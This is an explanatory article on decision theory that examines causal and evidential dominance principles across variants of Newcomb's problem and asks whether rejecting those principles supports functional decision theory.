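# Causal and evidential dominance principles, and whether rejecting them supports functional decision theory

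## Three decision theories and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. The orthodox answer is that a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Three theories disagree about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probabilities of what an act would bring about. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probabilities the agent would have on learning that they had performed the act. Functional decision theory (FDT), which is much newer, uses the probabilities of what would happen if the agent's decision procedure were to select the act wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

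Much of the disagreement among the three theories concerns dominance, the principle that an option is irrational if another is sure to turn out better. CDT and EDT disagree about one version of this principle but both accept another, which applies when the agent knows exactly what each option will yield. FDT violates even this second version. Critics consider this a serious objection to FDT, while some of its defenders reply that the principle should be rejected. Both sides argue from variants of Newcomb's problem.

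### Acts, states and expected utility

An act is something the agent can choose to do. A state is a way the world might be that affects the result, and an act and a state together determine an outcome. The agent's credence in a state s, written P(s), is their confidence, from 0 to 1, that s is the actual state. The utility of an outcome, written u, is a number representing how good the agent considers it.

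There is a small example in *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, an essay on the blog Moral Law Within. Someone going for a walk must decide whether to carry an umbrella, and their credence in rain is 20%. The utilities are:

| | Dry (80%) | Rain (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 10 | −5 |
| Umbrella | 8 | 2 |

No umbrella: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7

Umbrella: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8

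So the walker should leave the umbrella at home, though only by a narrow margin. Both sums use the same 20% because carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the weather. In other choices, the probabilities depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. His reasoning is wrong because studying makes passing more likely. Each state must therefore be weighted by its probability *if the agent performs the act*, and the three theories differ over what "if" means there.

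### The three formulas

EDT reads the "if" as ordinary conditional probability:

EDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

The sum runs over all states s. P(s | a) is the credence the agent would have in s on learning that they do a, and it equals P(s and a) divided by P(a). P(s | a) is undefined when P(a) is zero, so the EDT calculation requires an agent with some doubt about what they will do.

CDT replaces the conditional probability with a causal one:

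CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)

The "do" notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, represents an imagined intervention that sets the act to a, lets the change spread to whatever the act causes, and leaves everything else as it was. Older versions of CDT express much the same idea with subjunctive conditionals of the form "if I were to do a, s would obtain". In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested using these conditionals. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the suggestion in 1978, when they also distinguished causal from evidential decision theory. The two formulas agree wherever the act itself causes every correlation between the act and the states, but they can differ when the act is evidence for a state it does nothing to cause.

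Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, keep Pearl's intervention but move it to a different place. They treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function, which takes in the agent's beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. More than one physical thing can compute the same function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other's answer. In the same way, a psychological twin of the agent, or a predictor with a good model of the agent, will tend to arrive at whatever the agent's function returns. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and count causal dependence as a special case of it. The formula becomes:

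FDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(a, s)

Here G is a graph of logical and causal dependencies, and FDT(P, G) is the output of the agent's procedure given the credences P and that graph. u(a, s) is now the utility of the outcome when the procedure returns a and the state is s. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, summarizes the difference from CDT as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The drawback is that the agent must suppose that a function returns something it does not in fact return. This supposition is counterpossible, and nobody yet has a full theory of such suppositions.

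### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The small box is transparent and holds $1,000. The large box is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the large box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice, and put the million in the large box if and only if the prediction was one-boxing. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the boxes. The agent knows all this and, for simplicity, is assumed to value outcomes in proportion to the money.

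| | Million in the large box | Large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about the prediction, so its credence that the million is in the opaque box is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing.

One-box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

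The EDT agent takes one box. (The corresponding passage in Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly gives $999,000 for the first figure.) The agent would do the same with a much less accurate predictor. At accuracy r, one-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000r and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,001,000 − $1,000,000r, so an EDT agent one-boxes whenever r is above 0.5005.

A CDT agent assigns the same probability p to the million being in the opaque box whichever act it considers, because the act does not cause the prediction.

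One-box: $1,000,000p

Two-box: $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p) = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Under CDT, the expected payoff of two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever p is, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. But the predictor can follow this reasoning too and will usually have left the large box empty.

An FDT agent asks what would follow from each possible output of its decision procedure. The predictor's guess depends on that output, so the imagined intervention on the output also affects the guess. The large box would hold the million with probability 0.99 if the procedure returned "one-box" and 0.01 if it returned "two-box". The expected values are the same as under EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the FDT agent one-boxes.

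EDT and FDT agree here partly by coincidence. Suppose a lesion causes both a liking for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Many defenders of EDT deny this, arguing that an agent who already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from the choice. A CDT agent smokes, and so does an FDT agent, because a lesion does not model anyone's decision procedure and so does not depend on the procedure's output. Some predictors don't model the decision procedure either. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes one who goes only by the agent's eye colour, and an FDT agent who knew that would take both boxes.

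### Transparent Newcomb

In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the large box is also transparent, so the agent sees whether it contains the million before choosing. Suppose the million is there.

A CDT agent who sees the million still takes both boxes, because two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. An EDT agent now takes both boxes too. In the original problem, the choice was evidence about the contents of the large box, but an agent who can see the million already knows what the box contains. P(million | one-box) and P(million | two-box) are both 1, so the EDT agent prefers the option with the extra $1,000. If the agent sees that the large box is empty, both theories still recommend two-boxing, because $1,000 is better than nothing.

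An FDT agent who sees the million takes only the large box. Unusually, the agent still includes in the calculation the possibility that the large box is empty. Because of the observation, the agent evaluates what the procedure returns *on seeing a full large box*, and the predictor's guess was about exactly that output. Let q be the probability that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty.

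One-box on seeing the million: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000q = $990,000 + $10q

Two-box on seeing the million: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000q = $10,010 + $990q

Since q lies between 0 and 1, one-boxing is better by at least $979,010. The FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, even though it can see that the million is already there.

### Two rules for the predictor

That calculation assumed a particular rule for filling the large box. The original problem can use the rule "put the million in if and only if the agent will one-box", but Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work, explains why the transparent version cannot. Suppose an agent would take both boxes on seeing the million and only the large box on seeing it empty. Putting the million in breaks the rule because the agent then two-boxes, and leaving the box empty breaks it because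 the agent then one-boxes.

The predictor must therefore respond to the agent's policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation they might observe. Two versions are in use:

- **The full-box rule.** The million goes in if and only if the predictor expects the agent to one-box on seeing it. Yudkowsky and Soares use this rule, as does Arbital.
- **The either-way rule.** The million goes in if and only if the predictor expects the agent to one-box whatever they see. This is the rule in *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*.

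There are four possible policies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about whether the agent meets the condition in the rule, their expected payoffs are:

| Policy | Full-box rule | Either-way rule |
|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever the large box holds | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One-box if it is full, two-box if it is empty | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Two-box if it is full, one-box if it is empty | $10,010 | $10,010 |
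| Two-box whatever the large box holds | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Under the full-box rule, the best policy is to one-box on seeing the million and to two-box otherwise. An agent with that policy who finds the box empty still gets $1,000. Under the either-way rule, a policy of taking the $1,000 beside an empty box is enough to disqualify the agent from the million, so the best policy by a wide margin is to one-box whatever the agent sees. If the predictor errs and leaves the box empty, an agent with this policy takes only the empty box and gets nothing. Later results depend on this difference between the rules.

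Under the either-way rule, it also matters how FDT is stated. Suppose an agent who would two-box whatever they saw reconsiders one response at a time, holding the other fixed. Changing the response to a full box lowers the expected payoff from $11,000 to $10,990, and changing the response to an empty box lowers it to $10,010. Changing both at once raises it to $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses among whole policies, though nothing in their paper depends on it. Under the either-way rule, only that version reliably leads to one-boxing.

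### Where functional decision theory came from

FDT was developed largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, worked out its main ideas over years of discussion on LessWrong, the website of the "rationalist" community he founded. His exchanges with Wei Dai were especially important. The 2017 paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, names several academic forerunners, including Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier. Three years later, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) brought the theory to a leading philosophy journal, *The Journal of Philosophy*, presenting it as a remedy for counterexamples to both CDT and EDT.

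Academic philosophers have mostly been unenthusiastic about FDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, CDT remains the prevailing view among those who distinguish it from EDT, and the encyclopedia's long article on CDT gives FDT a single sentence. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz recounts refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. He recommended major revisions, but the editors had already seen one round of them and rejected the paper. Schwarz granted that it made a significant point but faulted its clarity, its arguments and its handling of the existing literature. Separately, he judged the theory to be wrong. William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* to try to understand why the rationalist community and academic decision theorists disagreed so sharply. One of its objections starts from a principle about choices in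 which the agent is certain of every payoff.

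## Dominance across states, with causal or evidential independence

Dominance reasoning is most useful to an agent who does not know what each option will yield. Such an agent may still see that one act has a better outcome than another in every state, and conclude that the second act is irrational. Nobody accepts this principle without restriction. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, show why with a case they call the Extortionist. A moviegoer parks her car, and an extortionist she has excellent reason to trust offers to keep her windshield safe for $10. If she refuses, he will smash it, and a new one costs $1,000.

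| | Windshield intact | Windshield broken |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10 | −$1,010 |
| Refuse | $0 | −$1,000 |

Refusing is $10 better in both columns, so by unrestricted dominance she should not pay. That is absurd, because she loses $10 by paying and $1,000 by refusing. The student who decided not to study for the exam made the same mistake of relying on unrestricted dominance.

The mistake is to compare the two acts within a column. Suppose the moviegoer refuses and comes back to a broken windshield. If she had paid, the windshield would have been intact and she would have lost $10, not the $1,010 shown in that column. Spencer and Wells define an act's *actual value* as the value of the outcome that would result from it. An act that does better in every column is sure to have the higher actual value only if the state would have been the same whichever act the agent chose.

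### Two kinds of independence

The usual fix is to require that the states be independent of the acts. Independence can be causal or evidential, so there are two principles. Both concern a set of states of which exactly one obtains, and assume that act A has a better outcome than act B in every state.

*Causal statewise dominance* holds that B is then irrational if the agent knows that the acts do not causally affect which state obtains. More exactly, the agent must know, for each state and each available act, that the state obtains if and only if it would obtain were they to perform that act.

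*Evidential statewise dominance* holds that B is irrational if learning which act the agent chooses would not change the probability of any state, that is, if P(s | a) = P(s) for every state s and act a.

CDT satisfies the causal principle and EDT satisfies the evidential one, by the same short proof. Causal independence makes P(s | do(a)) equal to P(s), and evidential independence makes P(s | a) equal to P(s). In either case the theory gives both acts the same weights, so that

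U(A) − U(B) = Σ P(s) · [u(A, s) − u(B, s)]

Every bracket is positive, so the sum is positive and the theory prefers A.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* generalizes the proof to any theory that scores an act by averaging over outcomes, with weights that may vary from act to act. If, under some condition, supposing either act, A or B, leaves every state with its original probability, the theory satisfies a dominance principle restricted to states that meet that condition. By this argument, FDT also has a dominance principle, for states that do not depend on what the agent's decision procedure returns.

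*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives an example in which EDT violates causal statewise dominance. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter arrives. An EDT agent pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. A CDT agent refuses, because paying costs $1,000 and has no effect on whether there are termites. An FDT agent also refuses, because whether there are termites does not depend on her decision procedure either. FDT's defenders therefore use dominance reasoning against EDT in this case.

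### The two principles in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the agent has no influence over what the large box contains. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty, so causal statewise dominance requires the agent to take both boxes. Many philosophers who defend two-boxing rely on this argument because it does not depend on a disputed formula for expected utility. Kment also presents a related argument, which goes back to Nozick. If the agent knew what the large box contained, whatever it was, they would take both boxes, and it seems that an agent who lacks this information should defer to their better-informed self.

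Evidential statewise dominance does not support two-boxing. The contents of the large box are not evidentially independent of the choice, since the choice is strong evidence about them. It is possible to describe the problem with other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a second table for it, in which the states are that the prediction is right and that it is wrong:

| | Prediction right (99%) | Prediction wrong (1%) |
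|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

These states are evidentially independent of the agent's choice, because the predictor is equally accurate about both options. They are not causally independent of it, because once the prediction has been made, the choice determines whether the prediction is right. But neither act is better in both states, so neither is dominant. No other set of evidentially independent states could make two-boxing dominant either, because EDT satisfies the evidential dominance principle and prefers one-boxing.

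If the predictor is certain to be right, the two principles contradict each other. The right-hand column of the table no longer applies, and one-boxing is better in the only remaining state, so evidential statewise dominance now requires one-boxing, while causal statewise dominance still requires two-boxing. Some philosophers think one-boxing is plainly rational in this version because the choice is effectively between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Causal decision theorists such as Howard Sobel disagree, pointing out that a one-boxer is certain to receive $1,000,000 but would have received $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

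The two principles agree in Transparent Newcomb. Once the agent has seen the million, only one state remains, and it is causally and evidentially independent of the act. Two-boxing is $1,000 better in that state, so one-boxing violates both principles. FDT and EDT both violate the causal principle in the original problem, but in the transparent problem FDT violates both principles, while EDT and CDT satisfy them.

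### The Semi-Frustrater

Spencer and Wells criticize causal statewise dominance even though they are two-boxers. They think the standard argument for two-boxing has a false premise. Their main counterexample is the Semi-Frustrater, a variant of their Frustrater case, in which a predictor tries to make the agent choose badly.

The agent must press a white or a black button, using either hand, and receives the contents of the box of the same colour. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. The $100 is in the white box if a predictor expected the agent to press black, and in the black box if it expected white. The agent gets an extra $5 for using the right hand. But the predictor has scanned only half of the agent's brain, so it is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and only 50% reliable about left-handed ones. The agent knows all this.

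| | $100 in the white box | $100 in the black box |
|---|---|---|
| White, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black, left hand | $0 | $100 |

The agent cannot influence where the money is. Pressing a given button with the right hand is $5 better in both columns than pressing it with the left, so each left-handed option is causally dominated, and CDT always recommends using the right hand. The average winnings look very different:

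Right hand: 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $105 = $15

Left hand: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $100 = $50

Spencer and Wells conclude that a rational agent must use the left hand but may press either button. If they are right, rationality sometimes requires a causally dominated act.

A two-boxer may think that this argument proves too much, since one-boxers also end up richer on average than two-boxers, and two-boxers do not take that as a reason to one-box. Spencer and Wells answer that the two results have different explanations. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers nearly always choose in a room that contains more than a million dollars, while two-boxers nearly always choose in a room that contains $1,000. One-boxers are richer because their rooms contain more money, and they would have been richer still if they had taken all of it. In the Semi-Frustrater, everyone chooses in a room that contains exactly $105, and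 left-handers leave with more of it. A defender of FDT will not accept this account of Newcomb's problem, since FDT holds that the contents of the room depend on the agent's own procedure. But the account gives two-boxers a principled way to treat the cases differently.

Spencer and Wells put more weight on a difference in what the agent can know. An agent has *stable access* to a quantity, such as actual value or causal expected utility, if they are in a position to know that a particular option maximizes it, and would still be in that position on the supposition that they choose that option. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem has stable access because they know that taking both boxes yields more than taking one, and would still know this if they decided to take both. In the Semi-Frustrater, an agent who becomes confident that they will press white with the right hand also becomes confident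 that the money is in the black box, so pressing black now looks better. If they switch to black, white looks better for the same reason. Spencer and Wells hold that a quantity can bear on what an agent rationally ought to do only if the agent can be guided by it, which requires stable access. On their view, causal dominance does not make an act irrational when the agent lacks stable access.

Under this explanation, a weaker principle still holds. If one option causally dominates *all* the others, a reasoner who knows their own mind and makes no logical mistakes will have stable access to the fact that it has the highest actual value, and must choose it. No option in the Semi-Frustrater dominates all the others, because pressing white with the right hand is worse than pressing black if the money is in the black box. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing dominates one-boxing, which is the only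 other option.

Even the weaker principle can fail for people who cannot work out which option dominates. Spencer and Wells imagine a firefighter who has calculated the causal expected utility of entering a burning building by each of three doors, but has lost the card with the results. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the other two scored 10 and 0, but not which of them scored 10. She has no time to recalculate. She should use the middle door, even if the right-hand door causally dominates the other two without her realizing it. However, this example concerns people with limited reasoning ability, and nothing in Newcomb's problem is hard to calculate.

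Spencer and Wells then offer a new argument for two-boxing. They distinguish what an agent rationally ought to do from what the agent objectively ought to do, which is to choose the act with the highest actual value, even if no one could know which act that is. Suppose one of two outer boxes holds $10, the other is empty, and a middle box holds $9. An agent who cannot tell the outer boxes apart rationally ought to take the middle box, but objectively ought to take the one with $10. Spencer and Wells claim that when an agent has stable access to the fact that an act uniquely maximizes actual value, the two oughts cannot differ, so the agent is rationally required to choose that act. In Newcomb's problem, that act is two-boxing.

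To resist, a one-boxer must deny that actual value sets the objective standard. Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, suggested to Spencer and Wells that the standard is instead the utility EDT would assign to the act if the agent knew every fact that is evidentially independent of the choice. They reply with another version of the three boxes. The right-hand box holds the $10, and the agent believes they are slightly intuitive, so reaching for a box is weak evidence that the $10 is there. The location of the $10 is then not evidentially independent of the choice, and Ahmed's standard implausibly implies that the agent objectively ought to take the $9. An advocate of FDT also needs a replacement for actual value, presumably the value of what would happen if the agent's procedure returned the act.

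The argument against causal statewise dominance does little to support FDT, whether or not that proposal succeeds. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent sees what is in both boxes and so knows the actual value of each option. Spencer and Wells consider such choices easy, and hold that an act in them is rational if and only if it has the highest actual value.

### The climb up Mount Olympus

Levinstein and Soares, who defend FDT, give their own example of a dominated act that an agent should choose. In "Death on Olympus", from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the character Death predicts where the agent will be on a certain day and goes there. Death is a perfect predictor and has already made the prediction. If the agent is somewhere else, they become immortal, which they value at $1,000. Travelling to Damascus or Aleppo is free. Climbing Mount Olympus costs $1,001, but if the agent dies there, they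 get to talk with the gods, which they value at $1,501.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Olympus is worse than both Aleppo and Damascus in every column. The agent cannot influence where Death is, so causal statewise dominance rules out the climb, and so does every standard version of CDT. (Levinstein and Soares exempt an unusual version by Wolfgang Spohn, which also recommends one-boxing.) Yet the agent knows that Death will be wherever they go, so Aleppo and Damascus will each yield 0, while Olympus will yield 500. EDT and FDT both recommend the climb.

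Dominance matters in Olympus because a causal decision theorist who accepts causal statewise dominance can't avoid the verdict by switching to another version of CDT. That move may be available in an earlier case by Ahmed, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* also uses. In that case, Death can predict everything except the toss of a truly random coin that the agent can buy for $1. With the coin the agent has an even chance of survival, and without it they are sure to die. Common versions of CDT refuse the coin because they value it at 499, while at least one of staying and fleeing is always worth 500 or more. But neither staying nor fleeing is better than the coin in both columns, and Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might buy it.

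The verdict that the agent should climb is persuasive, but it does not single out FDT. EDT also recommends climbing, although Levinstein and Soares argue that it does so for the wrong reason, since it treats any correlation as relevant. A two-boxer who follows Spencer and Wells can also accept the verdict, because neither Aleppo nor Damascus dominates every other option, and as soon as the agent settles on either city, they have reason to think the other would have been better. The case has the same structure as the Semi-Frustrater, with climbing in place of using the left hand.

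### When the past settles the choice

Kment's objection to causal statewise dominance does not require a predictor. It starts from another of Ahmed's cases, in which an agent is certain of determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. The agent can raise an arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws together rule out raising the arm.

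| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

The agent cannot influence the past or the laws, and raising the arm is $9 better in both columns. Causal statewise dominance therefore requires raising it. But if the agent raises the arm, P is false and they lose $1, while if they keep it down, P is true and they win $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that the agent should keep the arm down.

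On Kment's diagnosis, CDT goes wrong by giving weight to possibilities that the agent knows to be ruled out. To work out what would happen if they raised the arm, the agent imagines the past as it is, including a past that makes raising the arm impossible, and then imagines a small breach of the laws that lets the arm go up. Kment proposes instead that an agent assess each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with the *unaffected facts*, meaning all the facts on which the decision has no causal influence. The matching dominance principle tells the agent to prefer A to B if there is a set of states such that:

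- the agent is certain that the same state would obtain whether they did A or B;
- the probability of each state stays the same on the assumption that the unaffected facts leave A possible, and also on the assumption that they leave B possible;
- A has at least as good an outcome as B in every state, and a better one in some state with positive probability.

The arm case fails the second condition because the probability of P falls to zero if we assume that the unaffected facts leave raising the arm possible.

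Under Kment's theory, the rational choice in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's view of determinism. An agent who is certain that the unaffected facts determine the choice should calculate as EDT does and take one box, while one who is certain that they don't should calculate as CDT does and take both. An agent who is unsure should use a weighted average of the two calculations.

This produces a sudden jump. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent thinks the large box is equally likely to be full or empty. If the agent believes that the unaffected facts make one of the choices 99.99% likely without settling it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Raising that probability makes no difference until the agent is certain that the facts settle the choice completely, at which point one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Kment replies that the jump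 follows from the plausible assumption that one should assess an act on the supposition that it is possible. Under determinism, supposing that one-boxing is possible means supposing that it happens, which is strong evidence about the large box, while under anything short of determinism the supposition is no evidence at all. This explains the jump, but a reader who finds it incredible that such a fine point of physics could shift the difference in value between the two choices by nearly a million dollars could take the explanation as a reason to doubt the assumption.

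Kment's principle is more permissive than causal statewise dominance, since it allows one-boxing in some versions of the original Newcomb problem. In Transparent Newcomb, however, it requires two-boxing, even for a convinced determinist. Once the agent has seen the million, its presence has probability 1 on any assumption the agent still thinks possible, so all the principle's conditions hold.

Causal decision theorists have tried to handle deterministic cases without going as far as Kment. James Joyce argues that an agent whose act is already settled does not face a real choice, so deliberation should consider only the possibility that the act is not settled. If it is not settled, raising the arm is the better bet. Kment objects with a different wager. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise, while betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism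 is true and wins $1 otherwise. Joyce's reasoning seems to imply that even someone nearly certain of determinism should bet against it to win $1.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep CDT's conditionals but separate those relevant to deliberation from those that are not. A conditional such as "if I raised my arm, I would win $10" is irrelevant when the agent is certain that its coming true would break the laws. Without such conditionals, raising the arm is worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1. This repair also requires giving up causal statewise dominance in its general form, because it ranks keeping the arm down, the dominated act, above raising it.

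The repair has met two objections. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that Sandgren and Williamson's theory can preserve two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem, as they want it to. Kment adds to the arm case a coin that was tossed yesterday with a 40% chance of heads, and each bet now pays $1. Raising the arm wins if P is true or the coin fell heads, and keeping it down wins if P is true and the coin fell tails. Because either act could lawfully win or lose, no conditional counts as irrelevant, and the theory recommends raising the arm, just as ordinary CDT does. But P is false if the agent raises the arm and true if the agent keeps it down, so raising it has a 40% chance of winning and keeping it down has a 60% chance.

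### Replies to the unstable cases

The Semi-Frustrater and Death on Olympus are unstable for CDT because settling on any option it might recommend gives the agent reason to prefer another. Joyce and Frank Arntzenius reply that the agent's leaning toward an act is evidence about the prediction, so the agent should keep revising their probabilities and act only once further calculation changes nothing. In the Semi-Frustrater, a right-hander who does this ends up equally confident of pressing white and black, and so equally confident that the $100 is in either box. CDT then values each right-handed option at $55 and each left-handed option at $50. The agent no longer wavers between buttons, but CDT still recommends the right hand, even though the agent can work out that right-handers take home $15 on average. A committed causal decision theorist will say that this average reflects the predictor's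 skill and gives no reason to forgo a certain $5.

J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett instead change the decision rule. For two options A and B, their rule scores A by subtracting the expected utility of B from that of A, both calculated on the supposition that the agent chooses A. B is scored in the same way, supposing that the agent chooses B, and the agent should prefer the option with the higher score. Spencer objects that this rule sometimes forbids an option that the agent is going to choose, even though it looks better than every alternative given that they will choose it.

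Timothy Luke Williamson judged in 2021 that the debate was at a standoff. Later work has clarified the drawbacks of each position without ending the disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Gallow argued in 2024 that a theory which removes instability must also reject the sure-thing principle, which is a kind of dominance principle. In the same year, Rhys Borchert and Spencer argued that solutions to the unstable cases are hard to reconcile with two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which challenges the combination of views that Spencer and Wells had defended. *Tournament Decision Theory* also treats the dispute between causal and evidential theorists as unsettled, and develops a theory meant to keep the causal view's dominance reasoning but avoid its most worrying counterexamples.

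## Dominance between outcomes that are certain

The counterexamples to causal statewise dominance all concern agents who do not know which state obtains. A much weaker principle covers only agents who already know what each of two acts will yield. It appears under the name *Causal/Evidential Dominance* in *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, another essay on the blog Moral Law Within. Suppose act A yields outcome x and act B yields outcome y. An agent should prefer B to A if:

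- P(x | A) = 1 and P(x | do(A)) = 1;
- P(y | B) = 1 and P(y | do(B)) = 1;
- u(y) > u(x).

P(x | A) = 1 means that the agent would be certain of x on learning that they do A. P(x | do(A)) = 1 means that the agent is certain x would result if they did A. When all four probabilities are 1, the EDT and CDT formulas both give A an expected utility of u(x) and B an expected utility of u(y), so both theories satisfy the principle.

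### Why the principle needs both kinds of certainty

CDT need not agree if the certainty is only evidential. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* describes a choice between two boxes, Lefty and Righty. Both boxes contain $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take Lefty, and both contain $10 if it expected Righty. The agent is certain that the prediction is right. Taking Lefty is then conclusive evidence of $100 and taking Righty is conclusive evidence of $10, so an EDT agent takes Lefty.

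A CDT agent is indifferent. If c is the agent's credence that the boxes contain $100, each box is worth $100c + $10(1 − c). Gallow, who defends CDT, thinks Lefty seems attractive only because the agent mistakes control over their evidence about the money for control over the money itself. A friend who could see into both boxes would have no reason to prefer either. Causal/Evidential Dominance does not apply here because P($100 | do(Lefty)) is only c.

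EDT can violate a dominance principle that requires only causal certainty, because EDT cannot evaluate an act with zero probability. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an EDT agent who can take either $1 or $100 and is already certain of taking the $1. This agent takes the $1. A purely causal principle would rule out that choice, but Causal/Evidential Dominance does not apply, because P($100 | take the $100) is undefined.

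The evidential clauses make a difference only in cases like this. An agent who is certain that doing A would result in x, and who gives A a nonzero probability, will also be certain of x on learning that they do A. Gallow's boxes show that the reverse does not hold.

The predictor in Transparent Newcomb must be fallible for the same technical reason. If the predictor could not err, an agent who saw the million would know that they were going to take one box, and considering two-boxing would, according to Arbital, mean conditioning on a visible impossibility. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, two-boxing has a nonzero probability. An agent who sees the million is then certain, both causally and evidentially, that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,001,000. Causal/Evidential Dominance therefore requires two-boxing, and FDT violates the principle by one-boxing.

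### How neutral the principle is

Since CDT and EDT disagree about so much, a principle that both satisfy looks like a neutral standard for judging a third theory. It also fits a natural view of choice. Spencer and Wells quote Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1926 that a person with no doubts about anything will choose whatever they think leads to the greatest sum of good.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that any dominance principle is neutral and argue that every method of imagining alternative acts has its own notion of dominance. They compare imagining a one-boxer taking both boxes while the prediction stays fixed to imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Their point is about the original Newcomb problem, but it also applies to Causal/Evidential Dominance. In Transparent Newcomb, FDT assigns a probability of only 0.01 to getting $1,001,000 by two-boxing.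 If the principle also required FDT's probabilities to be 1, FDT would satisfy it too.

This reply is stronger in the original problem than in the transparent one. In the original, the dominance argument depends on a way of imagining acts that defenders of EDT already reject. In Transparent Newcomb, the causal and evidential methods agree with each other and with what the agent can see, while FDT requires the agent to give weight to a possibility that observation has ruled out. Agreement between two theories does not prove a third wrong, but defenders of FDT need a reason to reject the principle beyond the claim that it restates CDT.

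### Guaranteed Payoffs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses a similar principle, *Guaranteed Payoffs*, to argue against FDT. When a decision-maker is certain of the state of nature and of the utility of each action, the principle requires the action with the highest utility. MacAskill thinks such a person does not need expected utility theory to work out what to do. His example is the Bomb case, in which FDT recommends taking a box that the agent knows contains a live bomb.

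Guaranteed Payoffs requires certainty about the payoff of every available action, while Causal/Evidential Dominance requires it only for the two actions being compared. If someone can have $5, $10 or a lottery ticket, Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply, but Causal/Evidential Dominance still ranks the $10 above the $5. Guaranteed Payoffs also requires the agent to know the state, but this makes little practical difference, since an agent who knows every payoff can treat the remaining possibilities as a single state.

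The phrase "state of nature" raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is certain to be right. If "the prediction is right" counts as a state, the agent knows the state and knows that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. Guaranteed Payoffs would then require one-boxing, and CDT would violate it. MacAskill cannot intend this, since he calls the principle a constraint on any plausible theory and favours a version of CDT. A state of nature must therefore be something the choice does not affect. The "do" clauses in Causal/Evidential Dominance make that restriction explicit.

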